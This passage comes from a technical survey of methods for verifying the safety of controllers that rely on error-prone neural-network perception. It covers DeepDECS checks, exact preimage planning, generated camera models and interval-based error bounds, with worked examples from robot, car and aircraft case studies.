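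A POMDP could describe the same problem, but Calinescu and colleagues found that the available tools could not handle such combinations of requirements. Their controllers therefore react to the latest label and verdicts and do not maintain a belief state. This does not disadvantage the robot, because its model, unlike the warehouse example, draws a new situation with the same 25 percent risk at every look.

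### Why another check cannot hurt, in theory

Three further theorems compare the controllers that are possible with and without perfect perception. All three rest on one equation. Let x(a | k', v) be the probability that the controller takes action a after label k' and verdicts v. Someone who could see only the true class k and the action would find that the controller takes a with probability

x(a | k) = Σ p(k', v | k) · x(a | k', v)

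where the sum runs over all labels and verdicts. A controller that saw k directly and randomised with these probabilities would have exactly the same safety and journey time. For example, the robot that drives only after a passed "clear" is equivalent to one that sees perfectly, drives 57.9 percent of the time when the way is clear, and drives 3.2 percent of the time when it is on a collision course.

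It follows directly that every controller that relies on the network performs identically to some controller with perfect perception (Theorem 2). So if no controller with perfect perception can meet the requirements, no controller that relies on the network can either, and the engineer has to change the machine or the requirements.

Theorem 3 shows that the reverse fails whenever two true classes can produce the same label and verdicts. A robot with perfect perception can always drive when the way is clear and never drive on a collision course. To always drive when the way is clear, a robot that relies on the network must always drive after every pair that a clear situation can produce. In the table above, a clear situation can produce all four pairs, so this robot would have to drive every time, even on a collision course.

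Theorem 4 says that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. The proof constructs a controller that ignores the new verdict and does whatever the old controller did. The new check splits each old group in two, and for every true class and label the probabilities of the two parts add up to the old probability:

p(k', v, pass | k) + p(k', v, fail | k) = p(k', v | k)

The new controller therefore behaves exactly like the old one. It is among the candidates, so a complete search will find it or something better. The check doesn't have to be accurate. If it usually failed correct labels and passed wrong ones, the counts would show this, and the controller would give more weight to the failed labels.

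### Why it can hurt in practice

The proof of Theorem 4 uses exact probabilities, but DeepDECS estimates them from a finite test set. Each new check doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer inputs in each, which matters most for missed collisions because they are rare.

The robot's own matrices contain enough data for one check. The smallest count, 180, gives an estimated probability of 0.032, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.005. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025), a later study of the same kind of robot, has far less data. Its matrix includes 210 collision inputs, of which the network misses 10. The estimated miss rate is 4.8 percent, but this count is consistent with a true rate of about 2.6 to 8.5 percent.

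Suppose an engineer added a check to that system that was no better than tossing a coin. On average, it would put five of the ten misses in each group, but about a third of the time it would split them at least as unevenly as seven to three by chance. If the passed group received only three misses, the model's probability of a passed "clear" on a collision input would be 1.4 percent, when the true figure is 2.4 percent (assuming the overall miss rate is right). The search would then favour driving after a pass, and the computed risk would be about 40 percent too low. The passed group could even receive no misses, and the model would then treat a passed "clear" as completely safe.

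The search makes this worse. It compares thousands of controllers and keeps those with the best computed results, which tends to favor controllers that happen to benefit from errors in the estimates. Unlike FACT, which does so for the taxiing model, DeepDECS doesn't put confidence intervals around its error rates. An engineer could reduce the problem by using half of the test data to choose the controller and the other half to compute its safety.

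### Results for the robot and the driver

Calinescu and colleagues tested DeepDECS on two simulated systems, the robot and a car that drives itself but needs a human ready to take over. In the car, a network uses the driver's eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can then use any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. Every four seconds, the model adds 1 to a risk score if the driver is semi-attentive and 4 if the driver is inattentive. Alerts add to a nuisance score, and add more if the driver was already attentive. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk must stay at or below 100 and the expected nuisance at or below 6,000.

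They compared four set-ups: no check, the confidence check, the robustness check, and both. They scored each Pareto front by averaging the distance from every point on the perfect-perception front to the nearest point on the front being scored. Lower scores are better. The units differ between the two systems, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Set-up | Robot | Driver |
|---|---|---|
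| No check | 0.20 | 300.16 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

A second quality measure ranks the set-ups in the same order. One check brings most of the improvement, and adding the second brings less. The robustness check was slightly better for the robot, and the confidence check was clearly better for the driver.

The robot's results are weak evidence for robustness proofs in particular. Both of its checks are thresholds on the same gap, so the small difference between 0.14 and 0.13 may only mean that 0.8 wasn't the best confidence threshold. The improvement from using both checks shows that three levels of trust are better than two. A fair test of the robustness proof would compare it with a second confidence threshold, and neither version of the paper reports that comparison.

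Some of the driver's large improvement, the fall from 300 to 48, may come from a greater choice of controllers and not from better information about the driver. The driver's controllers are deterministic, with one fixed combination of alerts for each label and verdict. There are eight combinations, so 8³ = 512 controllers are possible without a check and 8⁶ = 262,144 with one. Even a coin toss would then be useful, because the controller could use one combination after heads and another after tails, and so reach compromises between risk and nuisance that no fixed rule can reach. Calinescu and colleagues say that a random check would neither help nor harm, which is right for controllers that can already randomise freely, like the robot's, but not for these. Testing a deliberately random check would show how much of the improvement comes from the greater choice of controllers.

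Calinescu and colleagues also built a baseline that treats every label as correct. For the robot, the baseline's predictions were too pessimistic, and only two of the controllers on its front appeared to meet the safety requirement. For the driver, none appeared to meet both limits. In both systems, the controllers' actual results differed considerably from the predictions. This is good evidence for including the network's errors in the model, but an ordinary confusion matrix also does that, without any checks.

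The 2022 paper also tested the robot's controllers in the simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The measured safety and time came closer to the predictions as the journeys got longer. The test data came from the same simulator, so the agreement supports the mathematics of the model but is little evidence of how the controllers would perform in a real warehouse.

The checks are fast. On an ordinary laptop, one verdict took between 0.2 milliseconds, for the confidence check alone, and 110.2 milliseconds, for both checks on the driver's network. Calinescu and colleagues compare the longer time with the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable. A fast robot would have less time to spare. The search for controllers is slower, but engineers run it once, before the system is in use. It took less than an hour on a laptop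 for the robot, and five hours on five processors for the driver. With both checks, the driver's system has 8¹² (about 69 billion) possible controllers, so a genetic algorithm evaluated up to 200,000 of them, and the resulting front is approximate.

### Later versions

DeepDECS relies on test data that represent the conditions in which the machine will operate. Fan and Lin drop the robustness verdicts and instead try to keep the error rates up to date. Their system monitors the network's recent accuracy, retrains the network when it falls too low, builds a new confusion matrix and searches for a new controller. A second copy of the network keeps the robot running in the meantime. In one simulation, where the robot met a much wider range of situations than the training data covered, average safety was 90.5 percent with these updates and 78.6 percent without them. A network that guessed at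 random achieved 81.2 percent because it made the robot wait more often.

Fan and Lin report that, according to their model checker, the safety of one controller falls from 93.51 to 78.78 percent when conditions change, but these figures need correcting. Recomputing the chain reproduces both numbers only if some safe journeys are counted as collisions. When the robot waits because of a real threat and the other agent then leaves, the chain keeps the old collision warning and records a collision as the robot drives off. The model printed in the DeepDECS journal paper stores the warning in the same way. Without this mistake, safety falls from 98.7 to 79.1 percent, so the change in conditions reduces safety more than the published figures suggest.

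Several of the DeepDECS researchers have since replaced the label and verdict with a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which builds this set from the network's past errors. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, as long as new data resemble the old. An easy image might give the single state "centre", and a harder one "centre or near left". The controller can therefore see which other states are plausible, while a failed check indicates only that something may be wrong.

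A shield then filters out the controller's unsafe actions. For each state, the shield allows an action if the best possible behaviour afterwards would keep the risk of failure over a short horizon below a limit. Given a set of states, it allows only the actions that are safe in all of them. If the set contains both "far left" and "far right", there may be no such action. The system is then stuck and has to stop, take another picture or call a human.

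Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft and 15 possible states. To compute the overall risk, they counted how often each set occurred in each true state and put these frequencies into a Markov decision process, much as DeepDECS does with its label-verdict pairs. Requiring a higher probability that the set contains the true state made failures rarer, but also made the sets larger and the system more likely to get stuck. At 95 percent, the system completed more runs than one that relied on single labels, but at 99 and 99.5 percent it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

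## Using the network's exact decision regions

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, and its developers know every weight in it. Yan and colleagues therefore compute the exact set of inputs that receive each label, known as the label's preimage. They plan with these sets rather than with error rates estimated from test data, such as those in a confusion matrix.

We can find the preimage of the label by hand for the toy network from the first section. The network assigns the label when 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 0.5 is positive. Working backward gives max(0, x1 − x2) > 0.25 and then x1 − x2 > 0.25, so the preimage is everything on one side of a straight line. This line also determines the local robustness of every input, because an input is robust to any change too small to carry it across the line.

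### Regions with flat sides

The same method works for larger networks of ReLU nodes. A ReLU node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. If the network has two inputs, the sum in a first-layer node is zero along a straight line, and the node's output is linear on either side of it. Fourteen nodes give fourteen lines, which cut the plane into at most 106 pieces. Within each piece, a network with one hidden layer is linear, so any two of its class scores tie along another straight line. The inputs that share a label therefore form polygons, or polyhedra if there are more than two inputs. Adding layers creates more pieces, but their sides are still flat.

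The paper's main example is a car looking for a parking spot in a square of 4 by 4 units. The network takes the car's coordinates and outputs one of 16 grid cells. It has one hidden layer of 14 ReLU nodes, and Yan and colleagues trained it on randomly generated data. They computed its preimage with a method by Matoba and Fleuret that works backwards through the layers. The 16 classes occupy 62 polygons, whose edges only roughly follow the grid the network was meant to learn.

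### The neuro-symbolic POMDP

Yan and colleagues build these regions into a new kind of model, the neuro-symbolic POMDP, which has an environment and an agent. The environment has a continuous state, such as the car's position. The agent has a finite memory, made up of a local state and the network's latest label. In the parking example, the local state records which of two spots the car currently prefers.

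At each step, the agent chooses an action. Its local state changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the old local state, the old label and the action. The environment also moves at random to one of finitely many next states. The network then computes a label from the environment's new state, and the agent stores it.

Only the last of these operations involves no chance. In the notation of the first section,

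O(o | s) = 1 if s lies in the preimage of o, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot's network labels an obstacle "near" when it is less than 3.2 metres away and "far" otherwise, and the robot's belief about the distance is uniform between 2 and 4 metres. The "near" region covers 1.2 of those 2 metres, so the probability of a "near" label is 0.6. A "near" label rules out every distance above 3.2 metres, so by Bayes' rule the new belief is uniform between 2 and 3.2 metres. The 0.6 comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty about the distance, because the network always gives the same label at any given distance.

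Now suppose the designers wanted "near" to mean less than 3 metres. The network is then wrong at every distance between 3 and 3.2 metres. In a confusion matrix for this stretch, the network would label 20 percent of far positions "near". After one "near" label, the probability that the obstacle is more than 3 metres away is 1/6, whether the planner uses the matrix or the exact regions. If the robot stays where it is and looks again, the second label will also be "near", so with the exact regions the probability remains 1/6. A planner with the confusion matrix treats the second label as new evidence and lowers the probability to about 4 percent.

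The robot can use the error to estimate distance when the network errs in the same place every time and the planner knows where. If the robot drives forward in steps of 0.1 metres and the label changes from "far" to "near", the obstacle must now be between 3.1 and 3.2 metres away, even though "near" is wrong by the designers' standard at that distance.

### Planning over regions

A POMDP planner has to compute the expected future reward from each belief. When the set of states is finite, planners typically keep a list of plans, each with a value for every state. A plan's value under a belief is the average of its state values, weighted by the belief, and the planner uses the plan with the highest value. When states are continuous, each plan needs a value function over the whole state space, called an α-function, which in general can have any shape.

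Yan and colleagues show that it is enough to use α-functions that are constant on each of finitely many regions. Their proof assumes that, for any division of the space into target regions, there is a finite division into starting regions such that all states in a starting region earn the same rewards and reach each target region with the same probability.

A Bellman backup computes the value of acting now from the value of what follows. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points from any distance up to 3.2 metres and 4 points from farther away. The robot first tries to move 0.5 metres closer, which works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. From up to 3.2 metres, it gets 10 points either way. Between 3.2 and 3.7 metres, it gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points on average, and beyond 3.7 metres it gets 4. The new value function has three pieces instead of two, but it is still constant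 on each. It remains piecewise constant after adding a reward that is constant on regions or discounting later rewards by a fixed factor.

Repeating the backup for every combination of plans converges to the best possible values, but the list of plans grows too fast to be practical. The parking model has 5 actions and 32 agent states (two preferred spots times 16 labels). If the backup starts with one α-function, the paper's formula gives 5 α-functions after one round and 5³³, or about 10²³, after two.

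Yan and colleagues therefore developed NS-HSVI, which computes values only for beliefs relevant to a given starting belief. It keeps a lower bound on the value, built from α-functions, and an upper bound, built from beliefs it has evaluated. From the starting belief, it follows the action that looks best under the upper bound, then the label that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. It updates both bounds along the way and repeats the search until the gap at the starting belief is below a chosen tolerance. The value of the resulting strategy is within that tolerance of the best possible value.

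The algorithm can store beliefs in two forms. A particle belief is a set of weighted points, which is quick to update but gives no probability to positions between the points. A region belief spreads probability evenly within each of one or more polyhedra, such as the interval between 2 and 4 metres. Updating a region belief takes longer because the algorithm must move, cut and measure the polyhedra, and it works only for motions that keep the probability even within each polyhedron.

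### Parking a car and avoiding an aircraft

All the published runs finished within an hour on a 2.1 GHz processor. The table gives the time in seconds to compute the values.

| Task | Particle beliefs | Region belief |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4 × 4, no obstacle | 33 to 36 | 99 |
| Parking, 4 × 4, one obstacle | 42 to 88 | 80 |
| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 1,337 to 1,820 | 2,075 |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 228 to 1,467 | 995 |
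| Aircraft, 15 actions | 127 to 358 | 2,419 |

The bounds for parking are very tight. In the small car park without obstacles, the value of the region belief lies between 2,047.9992 and 2,048. The car earns 1,000 points for every step it spends in the parking spot, discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step. A car that arrives after four moves and stays there earns 1,000 × 0.8⁴ / 0.2 = 2,048 points, so the computed strategy needs four moves. In the larger car park, the value of 343.6 corresponds to twelve moves. The network for the larger car park has only one more node but 64 classes, and the α-functions in one run contained 1.4 million regions.

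The rewards must be chosen carefully. In the 4 × 4 model, the car earns points when the network's label matches the parking spot's cell, even if the car is actually somewhere else. Collisions depend on the car's true position, but the planner weighs the collision penalty against the parking reward. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it chose a strategy that could drive through the obstacle, while with 5,000 points it chose one that went around.

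The aircraft case uses VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. Each of its nine networks has 16 hidden nodes. The inputs are the relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the output is one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The agent sees the advisory and chooses a vertical acceleration. It loses 1,000 points if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically when they lose horizontal separation.

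The computed strategies avoided the other aircraft, in some cases narrowly. Their lower bounds lie between −1.24 and −0.07, and no strategy can score above zero. The gap between the upper and lower bounds exceeds the stated tolerance of 0.1 in seven of the eight runs. A score near zero doesn't prove safety, because each second of delay multiplies the penalty by 0.75, so a certain collision 20 seconds ahead would lower the score by only about 3 points. Proving that a strategy is safe therefore requires a separate check that none of its paths enters the danger zone.

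Yan and colleagues also compared NS-HSVI with SARSOP, one of the fastest planners for POMDPs with finitely many states. The car can reach only finitely many positions from a few starting particles, so they listed all those within four or six moves and gave SARSOP the resulting finite model. They then shifted the starting particles slightly, as if the car had misjudged its position, and looked up the values each method guaranteed. SARSOP was faster, but for small shifts NS-HSVI's guaranteed values were at least as high, because each of its backups covers the whole region around a point. SARSOP's values also depended heavily on how many moves the finite model included. Region beliefs were more robust than particles to the same kind of disturbance.

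This is a fair test of a wrong starting position. Both planners used the true network and the true coordinates, so it doesn't test a wrong model of the network's input.

The approach also extends to games. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models two agents with opposite goals, such as two cars in one car park, and proves that values that are constant on regions still suffice to approximate the value of the game. Both agents know the full state in that model, but in a later version one of them sees only its network's labels.

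### The missing camera

The networks in both case studies receive physical quantities rather than camera images. The parking network takes the car's coordinates and the VCAS networks take altitudes and times, so a preimage in the network's input space is already a region of physical states. For a network that takes images, the preimage is a set of images, but a planner needs the corresponding set of positions. Finding that set requires a function from positions to images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that no equation gives the pixels of a real camera image from the physical state.

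The problem is worse for this method than for a confusion matrix, because this method's observation model gives some labels zero probability. Suppose the computed boundary is 3.2 metres, but in dim light the real network outputs "near" up to 3.4 metres. If an obstacle is at 3.3 metres, the robot receives the label "near" and assigns the true distance zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probabilities, so no later label can change that. A confusion matrix with a 1 percent error rate at that distance would have kept the probability above zero.

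### Generated images

One response is to train a second network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) does this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. It outputs an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining the generator to the network that steers the plane gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

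Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that any generated image could produce, and therefore which cells the plane could reach next. If no sequence of cells from a given cell leads off the runway, every start in that cell is safe. They proved that the plane stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is within 10 degrees, the plane gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds.

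That sounds much better than the results for TaxiNet, a different network for the same kind of task. But Katz's images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the paper leaves other weather and times of day to future work. Boeing's images included dark ones, and TaxiNet made far more errors on those. A proof about generated images can't reveal failures in conditions that the generator wasn't trained to produce.

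The proof is too optimistic if the generator leaves out images that the camera produces. Mode collapse, a common fault in GANs, caused one of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained to draw only views between the dashes of the centre line. If the generator adds images that no camera would produce, the proof becomes needlessly conservative or fails. The generator they chose often drew such images when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the team narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8.

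To see what the generator missed, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. The distances were mostly small, but a small difference in pixels can still change a network's output. If every real image lay within ε of a generated one, and the network were locally robust within ε of every generated image, the proof would also cover the real images. Katz and colleagues mention combining the generator's variation with small pixel changes as future work. The distance would still be an estimate from sampled images.

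A planner also needs probabilities, and the taxiing proof has none, since it covers all generated images alike. Writing g(s, z) for the image the generator draws from state s and extra numbers z, the observation model would be

O(o | s) = the probability, over random z, that the network gives g(s, z) the label o.

This depends on how often each z occurs. A GAN learns these frequencies from its training images, so the result has the main weakness of counting errors on test data, plus the generator's mistakes. The alternative is to make z part of the state. The label is then deterministic again, and the belief covers the lighting as well as the position, but the engineer has to model how the lighting changes.

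### How much variation to keep

Researchers disagree about the extra numbers. Geng and colleagues remove them, arguing that they have no physical meaning, so their ranges have to be wide and the verifier covers far more images than the camera would ever produce. Their model draws exactly one image for each state, and its training puts most weight on the pixels that influence the controller. In four simulated tasks, its bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's.

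Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that one image per state leaves out the variation that makes vision hard to verify. This objection is decisive for an observation model wherever light or weather changes, because one image per state would give each position a single, certain label. Akinwande and colleagues keep the extra numbers but tie each to a physical quantity with a known range, such as lighting, so that a proof over those ranges covers a stated set of conditions.

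Their model's images are also more faithful than the GAN's. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, their model scored 0.823 for colour images of a road scene with 29,000 parameters, while the GAN scored 0.489 with 3.86 million.

They tested verification on a car that must brake for an obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images and dividing the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as unsafe if at least one starting state in it leads to a failure. They compared the results with those of the method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which analyses several steps of the loop together to get tighter bounds.

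| Camera model | Method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The only complete result is for the grey GAN, whose images score just 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones that Akinwande and colleagues hadn't yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. More accurate perception networks are also harder to verify. A larger network of a more modern design cut the average distance error from 0.38 to 0.17 metres, but in about 10 GPU-hours they could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler network.

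All these guarantees apply to the imitation camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that it has no formal link to the real one, and their frames come from a simulator. A better similarity score makes the proof more relevant, but it doesn't measure how often a real image would change the car's braking.

### Drawing the scene by geometry

The other approach derives the image from the laws of perspective. In the simplest camera model, the pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance proportional to X/Z from the centre of the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) applies this to an aircraft approaching a runway. Division by Z isn't piecewise linear, so the method describes the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway appear in the image. From those coordinates, a ReLU network can compute which pixels the runway's edges cover, so a verifier can analyse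 the camera and controller as one network.

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses similar geometry to design the perception network itself. Parts of the geometric model change in predictable directions as the aircraft moves, which makes it possible to bound the error of the network's position estimate. The paper tests this approach on data from event-based cameras, which record changes in brightness.

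A geometric model needs no training images and isn't subject to mode collapse. Its errors come from what it leaves out. A model made of two runway edges has no skid marks, shadows or snow, so a proof based on it doesn't cover images that contain them. Geng and colleagues find that such models work well in structured places such as runways and marked lanes, but poorly elsewhere. A warehouse aisle with arbitrary obstacles is much less suitable.

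NS-HSVI wouldn't work on the taxiway even with a perfect camera model, because the equation for the plane's sideways movement contains the sine of its heading, which turns flat-sided regions into curved ones. Yan and colleagues say their method wouldn't work on the horizontal version of their aircraft system for a similar reason.

### How large a preimage can get

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing an exact preimage is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Recent work therefore approximates the preimage. An inner approximation contains only inputs that receive the label, and an outer approximation contains all of those inputs and possibly others.

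*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that computes both kinds of approximation. It encloses the preimage with flat boundaries and splits the problem wherever a ReLU node could be either on or off. For a VCAS network, it found an inner approximation covering more than 90 percent of the preimage in 0.8 seconds. For the hardest of the paper's five small control networks, it had covered only 47 percent after ten minutes.

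PREMAP2 was also tested on networks that read traffic signs from images of 32 × 32 pixels, with only a small patch, between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels, allowed to vary. Within ten minutes, it reached its 90 percent target in 85 percent of cases for a fully connected network and in 70 percent for a convolutional one, the usual design for images, compared with 50 and 36 percent for the previous version. This is progress, but varying at most 36 pixels covers only a small part of the set of images a camera might produce. PREMAP2 can also weight inputs by how likely they are, which an observation model would need.

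*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives up certainty to find the regions faster. Its method, RF-ProVe, learns them from sampled inputs and guarantees with high confidence that the learned regions contain few inputs from outside the true regions and cover most of the inputs inside them.

NS-HSVI can't yet use approximations like these directly, because it relies on every state in a region receiving the same label. Yan and colleagues list approximate preimages as future work. In the one-dimensional example, if a tool proves only that the label is "near" up to 3.1 metres and "far" beyond 3.3, the probability of "near" is known only to be between 0.55 and 0.65. After a "near" label, the robot must then keep every distance up to 3.3 metres in its belief, or it could rule out the true distance.

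## Replacing single error rates by guaranteed ranges

An approximate preimage gives the robot a range of probabilities for each label. A finite set of test images also gives only a range, because many different error rates could have produced the same counts. An engineer who puts only the most likely rate into the model may approve a system that would fail its requirement at another rate that fits the data almost as well. Several research groups therefore build the observation model from ranges and compute the lowest probability of safety that the ranges allow.

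### Errors that never appeared in the test

The problem is clearest when the error count is zero. In Boeing's taxiing data, the network never labelled a left heading as "right" in 2,101 images, so the estimated probability of this error is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no error in 2,101 independent images would be (1 − p)²¹⁰¹, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 0.0014. At 95 percent one-sided confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.14 percent, or one image in 700.

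Such an error would matter because, in the published model, a plane that points left but is labelled as pointing right turns further left, beyond the permitted 35 degrees, unless the network also places it left of the centre line. If the error rate were one in 700, a plane that took 100 pictures while pointing left would have a 13 percent chance of at least one such error. The upper limit on an error rate is higher where there are fewer images. Only 398 images show a plane at the far left of the taxiway. The network placed none of them right of the centre line, but the limit for that error is still 0.75 percent.

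Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-count transitions they removed before running FACT should strictly have had their own unknown probabilities. In the one case where they could compare results with and without these transitions, removing them cut the computing time from 141 seconds to 6 and barely changed the intervals. But that case had a horizon of only 3 steps and started from a centred plane, so a rare error had almost no time to have an effect.

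The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't help, because it is also zero when the estimate p is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of the counts. For k errors in n images and a confidence level of 1 − α, its limits are the two rates at which

P(k or fewer errors) = α/2 (upper limit)

P(k or more errors) = α/2 (lower limit).

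If k is zero, the lower limit is zero. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prefer the Clopper–Pearson interval to the common Wilson interval because it reaches the stated confidence for every sample size and every true rate. Wilson intervals are narrower, but they can contain the true rate less often than the stated confidence requires, especially when that rate is close to 0 or 1.

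### From a range of error rates to a range of safety

Suppose the warehouse robot's miss rate of 10 percent comes from 20 misses in 200 pictures of a blocked aisle. The 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for the miss rate then runs from 6.2 to 15.0 percent. Solving the robot's two equations at both ends, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 20 percent, gives a probability of safe passage between 0.899 and 0.951. The single estimate of 0.926 met the requirement of 0.9, but the range extends just below 0.9, so it does not establish that the robot meets the requirement. With 100 misses in 1,000 pictures, the interval for the miss rate narrows to between 8.2 and 12.0 percent. The probability of safe passage then lies between 0.915 and 0.937, and the whole range meets the requirement.

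An interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities, extends this calculation to larger models. The probabilities for each state and action must still add up to 1. To find the lowest probability of safety, a model checker first gives each possible next state its minimum probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the next states from which safety is least likely, up to each one's maximum.

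Zero counts cause a technical difficulty here too. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* requires a lower limit above zero for every possible transition, because the algorithms rely on the set of possible transitions being fixed. An error that never occurred in the test has a lower limit of zero, so the engineer has to substitute a tiny positive number. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that confidence intervals exclude zero given enough samples, but this doesn't help with an error that hasn't occurred yet.

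### Errors caused by coarse states

A confidence interval covers the error from having too few images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same work, also aims to cover the error from dividing continuous quantities, such as distance, into bins. The engineer does this because a model checker needs a finite number of states. The detector's performance changes within each bin, but the table has only one entry per bin.

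One of their test cases shows how large this error can be. It uses an artificial detector that notices an obstacle x metres away with probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

The probability of detecting the obstacle follows a logistic curve, falling from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. If one bin covers this whole stretch and the test images are spread evenly over it, the estimate approaches 0.5 as the number of images grows, and the confidence interval shrinks around 0.5. The car's chance of detecting the obstacle at 40 metres is then well below the entire interval, and adding more images doesn't correct this error.

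Their method has three steps. First, they divide the state space into a set S of bins, either of equal size or with equal numbers of images. Second, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, at level 1 − α/|S|, where |S| is the number of bins. Third, they fit a logistic curve to all the data and measure how much it varies within each bin:

δ = (highest value of the curve in the bin) − (lowest value in the bin)

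They subtract δ from the lower limit of the interval and add it to the upper limit. In the example above, δ is 0.245, so even with unlimited data the range for that bin would run from about 0.26 to 0.74, which is twice as wide as the true variation. The extra width is necessary because the average could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest true rates, depending on where in the bin the images came from.

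The confidence level 1 − α/|S| comes from the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. With 10 bins and α = 0.05, each interval misses its true average with probability at most 0.005, so all ten contain their true averages with probability at least 0.95. With 95 percent confidence per interval, the union bound would guarantee only 50 percent for the whole set.

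The ranges form an interval MDP for the detector, which Cleaveland and colleagues combine with a model of the vehicle and its controller. The vehicle model contains every bin the vehicle could reach next from a given bin after a detection or non-detection. It assigns no probabilities to them, so the model checker evaluates the worst and the best of them. The detector and vehicle models can use different bins.

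The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the test data, the true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values the model checker computes. To prove it, suppose that a bin's confidence interval contains the true average detection rate. The average lies between the bin's lowest and highest true rates. If δ is at least as large as the gap between those two rates, no point in the bin has a rate further than δ from the average, so the widened range covers every point. The union bound extends this to all bins. The combined model then includes the real system's behaviour as one of its possibilities. (The appendix adds up the bins' success probabilities in the last step, which is a slip. The main text correctly adds up the failure probabilities.)

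The theorem therefore requires the fitted curve to vary at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical investigation to future work. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall with distance, and it is almost flat where detection is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If a detector worked well at 20 and 30 metres but badly at 25, the curve would miss the dip, and δ would be too small there.

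An alternative is to assume a known Lipschitz bound on the detection probability. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses such bounds to obtain ranges that hold throughout each region, for systems whose motion is unknown. These ranges don't depend on a fitted curve, but someone has to supply the bound, and a trustworthy one seems hard to obtain for a camera and a large network.

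### Choosing the width of the bins

Narrower bins reduce δ, but each contains fewer images, and each interval needs a higher confidence level because there are more bins. The table shows the effect for the artificial detector in a bin centred at 35 metres, assuming that 2,000 images are spread evenly over 50 metres and that the detector finds the obstacle in half of the images in that bin.

| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling margin | δ | Total margin on each side |
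|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 400 | 0.065 | 0.245 | 0.31 |
| 5 m | 200 | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.22 |
| 2 m | 80 | 0.169 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 1 m | 40 | 0.241 | 0.025 | 0.27 |

The best bin width is between 2 and 5 metres. Even there, the detection rate could range from about 0.28 to 0.72, and the uncertainty grows when the outcome depends on several images. With the 5-metre bin, the probability of missing the obstacle in all five of five independent images can be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 percent under the model. With the true rates in that bin, it would be between 1.6 and 5.6 percent.

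More images make narrow bins affordable, although they also give the model checker more states to analyse.

### The braking car

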